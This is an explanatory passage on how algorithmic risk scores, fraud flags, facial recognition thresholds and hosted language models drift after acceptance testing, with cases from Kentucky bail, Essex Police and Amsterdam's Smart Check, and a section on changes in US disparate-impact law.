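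Koepke and Robinson's argument is therefore a good reason to check a tool's calibration soon after a reform, but not to assume that the tool overstates risk, because reforms differ in their effects. Reminders probably reduce missed hearings, whereas abolishing cash bail may leave the risk about the same.

### What the records count

A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but its data usually show only whether the police arrested that person again. The federal prison system's risk tool also predicts rearrest. Some offences never lead to an arrest, and the police sometimes arrest innocent people. Setting aside wrongful arrests, the rearrest rate is the share of people who offend multiplied by the share of offenders whom the police arrest.

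Suppose 20% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence within a year. The police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second, so the recorded rates are 10% and 5%. A score that accurately predicts arrests would rate people in the first neighbourhood twice as risky. It could pass a calibration test in both places, because the test uses the same arrest records.

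Now suppose the police stop making arrests for some minor offences, and the first neighbourhood's recorded rate falls to 6%. The tool's 10% predictions are now too high, although residents offend as often as before. Recalibrating the tool would improve its predictions of arrests but move them further from the 20% who actually offend. Recalibrating may still be right if the court only wants to predict offences serious enough for an arrest. The court has to decide which outcome it wants to predict, because it cannot learn that from the arrest data.

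Benefit records have the same problem. An overpayment means only that an agency paid someone more than the rules allowed. The claimant may have lied, misunderstood a form or reported everything correctly, with the office making the mistake. Fraud requires intent, which a payment record does not show. In the benefit office, suppose 150 of the 1,000 wrongly paid claims involve fraud and the system flags 80% of them, the same share as for other errors. Of its 1,700 flags, 800 (47%) are right about the payment, but only 120 (7%) involve fraud, so it would be badly wrong to describe the system's 47% precision as its success rate at catching fraud.

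The office can also change the system's precision by changing what it counts as an error. Suppose it ignores discrepancies under $50, which account for 300 of the wrongly paid claims. The system had flagged 240 of these, and all 240 now count as false positives. If the office instead starts treating late paperwork as a payment error, another 500 claims count as errors, including 150 that the system had flagged.

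| | Original definition | Small discrepancies ignored | Late paperwork included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that count as wrong | 1,000 | 700 | 1,500 |
| Correct flags, out of 1,700 | 800 | 560 | 950 |
| Precision | 47% | 33% | 56% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 63% |

The system flags the same people in all three columns. It breaches the contract's 40% precision floor under the narrower definition but passes easily under the broader one, which counts 150 investigations over late paperwork as successes. Officials set the floor to protect people whose claims were in order, but the broader definition removes some of them from that group.

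The narrower definition is harder to judge. The breach could mean the office has found a real weakness, since investigators are spending time on trivial sums. But the supplier built the system to find discrepancies of any size, and it still does that as well as before. Calling this a technical failure would hide that the office changed the task.

### Kentucky's 2011 law

Officials can change what happens to someone with a given score even if the score and the recorded outcome stay the same. Kentucky judges could choose whether to consult a pretrial risk score until a law that took effect in June 2011 required them to consider it. The law also made release without a cash payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and required judges to give a reason for departing from that default.

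In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson used data on more than one million criminal cases to study the results. Bail decisions changed sharply at first, but the share of defendants released before trial rose by only about four percentage points. If judges had always followed the recommendations that came with the scores, 90% of defendants would have received immediate release without a cash payment, but only 29% received it at the first bail decision. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose as a result of the extra releases.

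The changes then faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. The default remained in the law, so someone who read only the statute would have thought that a moderate score still carried the same consequence. A test of the tool's error rates would not have shown the change either, since it would compare scores with defendants' later conduct rather than with what judges did with the scores.

The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where the recommendations given to judges changed between 2011 and 2013 while the predictions stayed the same. Albright found that the recommendations themselves affected the judges' decisions. An acceptance test that covers only predictive accuracy therefore leaves out part of what influences judges.

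The same label can also lead to different treatment for different groups. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants. If so, equal error rates in the labels would not protect the two groups equally. Stevenson's study found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention after accounting for different regional trends. Judges could still have read the labels differently, because they may already have treated the two groups differently before the law.

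Judges outside Kentucky have also departed from risk tools' recommendations. *Judging Risk*, an article on how judges use risk scores, reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, did so up to 66% of the time. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines one possible influence, judges' concern about their own legitimacy. A score that seems to misrepresent a defendant can damage the standing of the judge who relies on it. If judges respond to that concern, a change in public scrutiny could alter how they use a score even if the law and the software stay the same.

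A harsher response should change the operating threshold too. The benefit office flags claims with more than a 30% chance of error, which implies, by the earlier formula *s* > 1/(1 + *c*), that it considers a missed error about 2.3 times as bad as a needless investigation. Suppose that suspending payments makes each false alarm three times as harmful. The ratio *c* then falls to about 0.78, and the threshold should rise to 56%. If the office keeps 30%, it is acting as though the suspension does claimants no additional harm. The exact figure depends on a rough judgement about harm, but the office should at least revisit that judgement when the penalty changes.

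### When a prediction changes its own outcome

Officials often act on a prediction to stop it from coming true, and if they succeed, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 would miss their hearings without help. A tool flags 300 people, including 150 of those 200. The court phones everyone flagged, and the calls prevent 60% of the absences in that group. A second court has the same number of likely absentees, but it picks 300 people at random and its calls have no effect.

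| | Good tool, no calls | Good tool, effective calls | Random flags, useless calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who miss court | 150 | 60 | 60 |
| Other people who miss court | 50 | 50 | 140 |
| All missed hearings | 200 | 110 | 200 |
| Measured precision | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Measured true-positive rate | 75% | 55% | 30% |
| Measured false-positive rate | 19% | 27% | 30% |

The first court prevents 90 missed hearings, which lowers its measured precision from 50% to 20%, the same as flagging people at random. If the calls worked every time, precision would be zero. A contract with a 40% precision floor would require the court to reject a tool that had helped cut absences almost in half.

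The other rows distinguish the two courts, but only because the example states how many people would have missed court without the calls. A real court sees 110 absences and has to estimate how many there would have been without the calls. Last year's total may be a poor guide if the mix of defendants has changed. Counting correct flags is not enough to estimate performance when acting on a flag can prevent the predicted absence.

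Retraining a model after a successful intervention can make outcomes worse. Suppose the court phones people whose predicted risk of missing a hearing exceeds 25%. After a successful year, only 20% of the people it phoned have missed court, so a retrained model might place them below the threshold. The court then stops phoning them, and half of them miss their hearings, as they did before the calls. The next retraining would move them back above the threshold. The training data need to record who received a call, or the model will attribute the effect of the call to the defendant's characteristics.

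Predictions can also affect which outcomes are recorded, making the predictions look more accurate than they are. Suppose officials label 100 people high-risk and 100 low-risk, and 30 people in each group break a condition of their release. Officers watch the high-risk group more closely, so they detect 27 of the violations in that group but only 15 in the other. The labels appear to separate the groups well, even though both groups broke conditions at the same rate. Random checks of the low-risk group could reveal that the gap comes from detection.

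In other cases the intervention changes behaviour itself. Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson found in a 2017 study of misdemeanour cases in Harris County that people held before trial were more likely to commit crimes later than similar people who were released. A tool that recommended detention could therefore help produce the later offences that seem to confirm its score. Random checks would not reveal this because the offences are real, so the court would have to compare detained people with similar people it released.

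### US discrimination law since April 2025

A fairness criterion may also depend on a legal rule that later changes. In US law, a practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on one group. Liability does not require proof of intent to discriminate. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978.

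In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). So far, its effects differ between public services and hiring.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers programmes that receive federal money, and several agencies had regulations that applied disparate impact to those programmes. The Justice Department ended disparate-impact liability under its own rules in December 2025 (CBS News, *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*). The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed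 in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule from the health department.

These changes matter because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations. That left enforcement to the agencies, which have now abandoned the rules. If the benefit office receives federal money, its 5-point limit on gaps between groups has much less support in federal law than it did in 2024, although a needless investigation is just as unpleasant for the claimant.

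Hiring law has changed less, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

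On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The Office calls the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional because they contemplate liability based on unequal effects alone, regardless of likely intent. Under its reading, job requirements and selection tests are presumed to be job-related, and employers need only a rational business purpose for them. The Office also argues that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded a promotion exam after white candidates did better on it. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

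The opinion does not repeal the statute. Crowell & Moring note that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the guidelines. According to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, the agency's agenda projected the change for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission sent the proposal to the White House for review. The EEOC says it can make binding regulations under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so withdrawing its guidelines would remove an official way of measuring disparate impact but leave the statutory claim in place.

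The federal government has changed its own hiring rules faster. OPM, which manages federal personnel policy, issued an interim rule that removes references to the guidelines but still requires selection methods to be job-related.

Suppose a city's hiring system shortlists 30% of applicants from group A and 21% from group B. The impact ratio is 0.70, below the 0.80 its contract requires. Under the guidelines, the city could defend its procedure by validating it, for example by showing that the scores predict job performance. Under the Justice Department's reading, the city starts with a presumption that the procedure is job-related.

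The supplier could reach 0.80 by lowering the cutoff for group B until the system shortlists 24% of that group. If the groups are racial, the 1991 Act already prohibited different cutoffs for employment tests. The Justice Department's opinion goes further and treats even neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which expects employers to consider equally effective alternatives that cause less disparity. A city might choose such an alternative because Title VII encourages it and then be accused of an unlawful motive.

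Whether the 0.80 clause is outdated depends on why the city adopted it. If the city wanted to avoid federal enforcement, the clause is now a poor guide, and forcing the ratio up could create a new legal risk. If it wanted to find hiring methods that exclude qualified people without a good reason, a low ratio is still a useful warning. The city would then have to investigate the method, which was always better than treating the ratio as a target. A clause that states its own formula and purpose is also easier to keep using after the guidelines are withdrawn than one that only requires compliance with them.

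Other laws may still give the city reason to keep the measure. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* says many states have been amending their laws to support disparate-impact claims. The experts in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep analysing adverse impact, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) gives similar advice. Some of this advice comes from people who sell compliance services, but the text of Title VII supports it. The federal retreat also faces challenges in court, including an October lawsuit over credit rules described in Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), though a ruling there would not decide what Title VII requires.

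The data behind the ratio may also become scarcer. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) covers a July proposal to end annual workforce reports from private employers, and Weinberg (2026), in *News & Commentary*, reports that the EEOC repealed workforce data requirements for federal agencies in November. Littler, another employment law firm, says Colorado will require its own reports from July 2027 even if the federal ones end. But workforce reports count employees, and an impact ratio needs the number of people who applied and the number selected in each group. A city that wants to keep the ratio should therefore require someone to collect those figures, since federal rules may no longer give its supplier a reason to.

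## When the system itself changes

A supplier can also change the software while the public body's population, rules and contract stay the same. Suppose the benefit office installs a new version of its model. The new version is slightly better at separating wrongly paid claims from sound ones, but it gives most claims higher scores. The office still flags every claim that scores above 30%.

| | Old version, threshold 30% | New version, threshold 30% | New version, threshold 45% |
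|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly paid claims flagged, out of 1,000 | 800 | 950 | 820 |
| Sound claims flagged, out of 9,000 | 900 | 2,250 | 810 |
| Precision | 47% | 30% | 50% |

The new model is better, but the office now investigates more than twice as many people whose claims were in order. Precision falls below the contract's 40% floor, so the office could reject the update, yet with the operating threshold set at 45%, the new version beats the old one on every row of the table. The floor is still a sound criterion, since it revealed a real harm. The operating threshold is out of date, and so is the acceptance test, which the office ran on software it no longer uses.

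Requiring calibration would not prevent this. A version that gave every claim a score of 10% would be perfectly calibrated in an office where 10% of claims are wrong, but it would flag no claims at a threshold of 30%.

### One number, two facial recognition systems

In live facial recognition, police cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts an officer if the score reaches the operating threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of passers-by on the watchlist who trigger an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of other passers-by who trigger one.

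The National Physical Laboratory (2023), the UK's measurement institute, tested NEC's NeoFace system, which police in London and South Wales use. In summer 2022, 401 actors, extras and police cadets walked past cameras at five live deployments in London and Cardiff, most of them about ten times. The laboratory mixed their photographs into a watchlist of about 180,000 police custody images to see how often the system found them. It then removed their photographs, so that any match would be false.

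The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy noted that the differences by race, age and gender were not statistically significant at a threshold of 0.6 or above. At 0.58 and 0.56, the system made more false identifications, and significantly more of them were of Black people. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told a parliamentary committee that the tests were "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*.

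A later test on the same footage supports that objection. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers a rival system, whose scores run to 100 instead of 1. Corsight's system falsely identified three people at a threshold of 55, while NEC's had falsely identified 33, 22 of them Black, at 0.56. The two thresholds can't be compared directly, even though they look almost the same, because neither is a probability and the companies' scales have no known relationship to each other.

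Essex Police uses Corsight's facial recognition system but carried over a threshold from NEC's. An early impact assessment said the force would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false positives equitable. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from a test of NEC's system, as Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes.

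### What can change, and what the buyer can see

| Change | Effect at an unchanged threshold | What the buyer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's update | The same case gets a different score | The version number, if the supplier discloses it |
| Retraining on new data | The same, even if the product's name and settings stay put | Often nothing, unless the buyer supplies the data or approves the release |
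| New settings, such as a minimum image size | The system scores a different set of cases | The settings the buyer controls, but perhaps not those the supplier changes remotely |
| Larger watchlist or database | More chances of a false match | The whole change, because the buyer compiles the list |
| Changed prompt to a language model | The model reads the task differently | Its own prompt, but not instructions the supplier adds |
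| Replacement of a hosted language model | Possibly everything at once | A new model name, if the supplier passes it on |

A buyer that cannot see a change may still notice its effects, for example if the number of flags jumps overnight. But an update can change who gets flagged while the total stays the same.

The effect of changing the watchlist's size is the easiest to calculate. If each comparison with a stranger's photograph has a small chance *q* of a false match, and the comparisons are roughly independent, the probability that a passer-by compared with *N* photographs sets off a false alert is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, or about *Nq*. A list ten times as long therefore produces about ten times as many false alerts. In the Corsight test at threshold 55, the false-positive rate was 0.17% with 180,000 images, which implies a rate of about 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 images and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800.

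Whether a system counts as fair can depend on the size of its image list. The National Physical Laboratory treats a system as inequitable if a statistically significant difference between groups has real consequences, for example if one group's false-positive rate exceeds the 1 in 1,000 that national police guidance suggests. With the same software at threshold 50, the estimated rate for Black women was about 1 in 370 with a list of 18,000 images, which fails this test, and about 1 in 3,700 with a list of 1,800, which passes.

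Raising Corsight's threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves false alerts, so a police force that made its watchlist ten times longer would need to raise the threshold by about 12 points to keep the false alert rate steady. The higher threshold would also make it miss more of the people it was looking for.

The mix of faces on the watchlist also matters, because it affects which passers-by resemble someone on it. Essex Police could track changes in this mix, but according to its *Live Facial Recognition*, the force does not routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists. The force also states on its website that the chance of a false alert is below 0.2%, "equating to" fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The percentage appears to come from the test with 180,000 images and the ratio from the estimate for 1,800.

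### Essex Police and the threshold of 55

When Essex Police bought the system, the supplier provided US government test results from 2022. In one of them, the system had identified 99.8% of people correctly. The force ran its own acceptance test over two days in July 2024, using officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, and concluded that a threshold of 45 was safe because it produced no false positives. It then set the threshold at 55 as a precaution and began regular deployments that August.

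Two independent teams later tested the system. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past working police cameras in Chelmsford in February 2025. The National Physical Laboratory reused its 2022 footage.

| At threshold 55 | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlisted people identified | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black people's rate minus white people's | About 10 points | 3.2 points |
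| Was the difference by ethnicity significant? | Yes | No |
| Conclusion about the threshold | It could safely be lower | Equitable at 55 and above |

Estimates differ more on whether the system finds half or nine-tenths of the people on the list than they do on fairness. Test conditions probably explain some of the difference. The laboratory filmed on bright days, used custody-style photographs taken the same day and asked people not to look down at their phones. Even so, the true-positive rate it measured ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus.

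A small check by the force gave a result closer to the Cambridge one. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, staff reran the footage at a threshold of 40. At 55, the system had produced five alerts, one of them false. At 40, it produced four more, all apparently of people on the watchlist, though staff could not confirm this. If all four were correct, the system had missed half of the eight people it could have found. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 40 to 55 lost only about one in sixteen.

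The two tests conflict less on fairness than their conclusions suggest. In both, the system identified Black men most reliably. In the laboratory's test, it identified 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of white men, a gap about three times its standard error, which would have been significant if only those two groups had been compared. But a large gap between the highest and lowest of six groups can easily arise by chance, and the laboratory's test of all six together was not significant. More Black participants also happened to attend on the day with the best conditions. The laboratory's result is compatible with no real difference and with one nearly as large as Cambridge found.

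The laboratory calls a system equitable whenever a test finds no significant difference, so this ambiguity counts in the system's favour and a smaller test is easier to pass. The problem is worse for false positives, because at 55 the laboratory had only seven false alerts, from three people. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that four of the Cambridge team's six false identifications were of Black people, who made up about a quarter of the sample. If the six errors were independent, an imbalance that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, but they may not be independent, because each actor walked past repeatedly.

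Lowering the threshold, as Cambridge suggested, would narrow one gap and widen another. These are the laboratory's figures with 180,000 images:

| Threshold | Black men identified | White men identified | False-positive rate, Black women | False-positive rate, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 97% | 92% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 96% | 89% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| 55 | 94% | 86% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 60 | 92% | 83% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

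Essex Police calls false alerts the central national concern. The laboratory also gives them more weight, because they may lead an officer to stop an innocent person. Matt Bland, who co-wrote the Cambridge study, was more concerned that an offender walking past the cameras is more likely to be caught if they are Black. Setting a threshold cannot determine which concern matters more.

Essex Police stopped using the system on 26 August 2025. The force says it paused after receiving the Cambridge report, and its *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) also links the pause to three false alerts in the preceding nine days. One scored 55.19, barely over the threshold. Another scored 75.46, although the laboratory had found no false alerts above 61. The watchlist photograph was a side view of a missing child. The laboratory had used front-facing photographs, so its error rates may not apply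 to a watchlist that includes family snapshots.

During the pause, the supplier changed the system. It raised the minimum size of a face in the live image from 50 to 60 pixels and set a minimum of 100 pixels for watchlist photographs. It also said it had reduced the difference in true-positive rates between groups. Minutes of the Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises the force, show that the two teams had returned results by November and that the supplier had made adjustments. The committee advised the force to ask both teams together why their results differed, and to plan regular tests.

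The force's published account of its testing doesn't mention repeating either study on the adjusted software. The evidence for the threshold of 55 therefore probably comes from an earlier version, even though Jennings calls any threshold "bespoke to the specific software". The supplier's changes may well have improved the software, but a supplier's assurance is weaker evidence than the tests that prompted the changes.

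Paul Taylor, the police service's chief scientific adviser, recommended against setting the threshold below 50 without exceptional need, or above 55, where the system would miss more offenders. He said a threshold of 51 would raise identifications by 1.7%, but that this was not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms. The 0.23% figure appears to be based on a watchlist of 180,000 images, since the laboratory's false-positive rate with that list was 0.17% at 55 and 0.52% at 50. Essex's watchlists average about 2,000 images. At that size the increase would be some 90 times smaller, or one extra false alert per 39,000 faces, and a typical deployment scans slightly fewer faces than that. The force might still prefer 55, but the case for it is weaker than the advice suggests.

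Essex Police kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. In the next 22 deployments the system scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the laboratory's rate, a watchlist of 2,000 would have produced about seven false matches. The 76 deployments before the pause produced four false alerts, compared with about 50 at that rate. So false alerts seem to be rare in Essex. But these records cannot show whether the system still finds Black people on the watchlist more reliably than white people, because nobody knows who on the list walked past without setting off an alert. Only another test with known participants could show that.

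### Hosted language models

A public body that uses a language model usually sends its text to a provider's servers and has no copy of the model. The benefit office might ask such a model to rate the urgency of each letter from 0 to 10, and have staff read everything above 7 the same day. Which letters exceed this operating threshold depends on the model, the prompt and any processing the provider adds. If someone adds "be cautious" to the prompt, more letters may score above 7 even though the model is the same.

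The best-known early measurement is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of code answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A programmer could delete the marks in seconds, but software that ran the answers automatically would have failed.

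The first draft of that study tested only prime numbers and reported that accuracy fell from 98% to 2%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that the model had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "composite", without checking properly in either version. Its behaviour had changed much more than its underlying ability. But a change in behaviour alone can mean that a system no longer meets a buyer's fixed threshold.

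Those were two dated versions, and a buyer could have stayed on the older one for a time. Output can also change within a version. In a 2025 post-mortem, Anthropic reported that a routing error had sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to wrongly configured servers, which degraded the answers. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, while the model's name stayed the same. That year, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab also sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. The server grouped requests differently depending on how busy it was, which slightly altered the arithmetic. Most of those differences would be harmless, but a letter that scores close to 7 could score above it on one run and below it on another.

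Buyers can reduce the risk by pinning a version, which means naming an exact dated release that the provider agrees to keep serving. Pinning prevents the provider from changing the model without notice and gives the buyer time to test a replacement and choose a new threshold. The servers, the safety filters and the buyer's own prompt can still change, and pinning lasts only until the provider retires the release. A pinned version also keeps its faults. If Essex Police had frozen every part of its system in 2024, the software would still accept the thumbnail photograph that caused the first false alert.

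### Retraining on newer patients

Hospitals can retrain a model on their own records, so they may know exactly when it changed but not what effect this had. Recalibrating the veterans' models sometimes restored average performance but left a gap between groups. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of retraining models, using clinical-trial data on 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The models predicted whether a patient would have a high-risk week, defined as more than three episodes of very high blood sugar lasting at least three hours each.

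They split each of four datasets into six periods and simulated a hospital that updates its model after each period. They left one model unchanged and trained the others on only the latest period, a random sample of all earlier data, or all earlier data. The table shows the average gap in true-positive rates between two groups, in percentage points.

| Groups compared | Never retrained | Latest period only | Random sample | All earlier data |
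|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Older and younger | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Models trained on all earlier data or a random sample of it were also more accurate, with an average AUC of about 0.64, compared with about 0.60 for models trained on only the latest period or never retrained. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that training on only the latest period consistently widened disparities. On average, it did produce wider gaps by age, education and income than training on all the data, but it produced the smallest gap by sex of the four strategies. Compared with never retraining, it narrowed the gaps by sex and education and barely changed those by age and income. A hospital would therefore need to decide which groups to compare before it could pick the fairest strategy.

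Retraining also flipped up to 7% of individual predictions between high and low risk from one version to the next. When the researchers trained many models that performed almost equally well, pairs of them disagreed on about 20% to 32% of predictions. An acceptance criterion based on AUC would not distinguish between those models, although they would select different children for extra care.

The models were weak, and trial patients may differ from those in an ordinary clinic, so these gaps may be larger or smaller in practice. The results still give a hospital good reason to retest each group after retraining, even if average accuracy has gone up.

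### Adjusting a vendor's scores from outside

Many public bodies can neither retrain a system nor inspect it. McConvey and colleagues studied the Ontario college's dropout predictions under the same limits. They built a model of the same type as the vendor's to stand in for it, using 46 facts known when a student enrols. They tuned each of their six fairness adjustments on one quarter of the records and tested it on another quarter, which covered 42,138 students.

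Before any of those adjustments, the team calibrated the scores, which barely changed the AUC, from 0.860 to 0.863. But the system wrongly expected 56% of struggling women to succeed, up from 48% before calibration. For struggling men, the share rose from 32% to 41%. No adviser would have contacted those students. A college that checked only the AUC after such an update would have seen a tiny improvement and missed the rise in these errors.

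One adjustment flips predictions that look biased. It cut the gap between women and men in the share of struggling students missed from 15.5 percentage points to 10.3, but it did so by missing far more of both, 84% of struggling women and 73% of struggling men. Another adjustment set a separate threshold for each group and missed only about 12% of struggling students in each, but it flagged half of all students, more than the 8% to 25% that advisers could handle.

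Two adjustments wrongly treated a small group as a disadvantaged one. One of them made the system predict success for more international students, who were already predicted to do well. The share of struggling international students that the system missed rose from 56% to 77%.

McConvey and colleagues had to tune every adjustment to one set of scores. If a vendor changed those scores, the college would have to tune its adjustment again, and if the vendor didn't announce the change, the college might not know it needed to. However, McConvey and colleagues did not test a vendor's update, and they could not check how closely their model matched the college's real one.

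## What public-sector audits found in systems already in use

The Ontario study simulated a purchase, so it could not show how a system treats people once an agency relies on it. Some auditors of live systems measure this by counting the people whom a system wrongly flags or leaves off a shortlist. National audit offices have mostly asked whether the agency itself tracks these errors. Such an audit can show that nobody is monitoring a system, but not what monitoring would have found.

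### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's caseworkers review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. According to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

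Amsterdam gave journalists the code for its welfare fraud model and ran their tests on records that it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the results, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the background. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

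The city chose the false-positive share as its fairness criterion because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. To measure it, the city only has to learn the truth about the people it flags. But the false-positive share equals (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is the group's base rate and FPR is its false-positive rate, so it can change when the base rate changes, even if the false-positive rate stays the same.

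Lighthouse Reports gives the first four rows of this table for the original model, and the base rates follow from them.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False-positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Base rate (implied) | 47% | 60% |

By the city's measure, the model was 29% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. But among flagged applicants, the Dutch were more likely to have been flagged wrongly, so if the city had chosen equal precision as its measure, it would have found bias against Dutch applicants.

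The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

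To correct the model, the city retrained it with different weights on the past cases. It gave less weight to justified investigations of people with non-Western nationalities and more to unjustified ones, and did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. For example, if 60% of a group's past investigations had been justified, counting each justified one as 0.83 of a case and each unjustified one as 1.25 cases makes it look as if half had been. The new weights weakened the link, in the data that the model learned from, between justified investigations and facts that are common among non-Western applicants.

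In the city's tests, this removed most of the gap by nationality. It left the gap between men and women in place and made matters worse for full-time parents, who already had a higher false-positive rate than other applicants. The city did not notice the effect on parents because its bias analysis left out whether applicants had children. The impossibility results rule out closing every gap at once while base rates differ, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs unavoidable.

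In its 2023 pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 live applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. In November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot.

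Smart Check failed criteria that were sound. The city had set its aims beforehand, and they still described the harm it cared about when the pilot missed them. The acceptance test was the weak part, and the retrained model had passed it on older cases.

The city's entry for the model in a government register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but still includes the claim, made before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry last changed in September 2025, nearly two years after the city gave up on the model.

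### Why the bias changed direction

The training data were unrepresentative. More than half of the past cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A model trained on such cases tends to overestimate risk among ordinary applicants, and Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for the pilot. A low threshold would explain the extra investigations, which the city could have fixed by raising it, but not why the model now wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

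A lower base rate should have pushed the gap the other way. Suppose the retrained model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group on records like those in the table. Its false-positive rate, the share of applicants with nothing wrong who were flagged, would have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in those records had nothing wrong. If only one in ten applicants in each group had a problem, the same false-positive rates would mean wrongly flagging 25% of all Dutch applicants and 34% of all non-Dutch applicants, so non-Dutch applicants would again bear more of the burden. If the city did balance the groups on data like these, the false-positive rates must have changed in the pilot.

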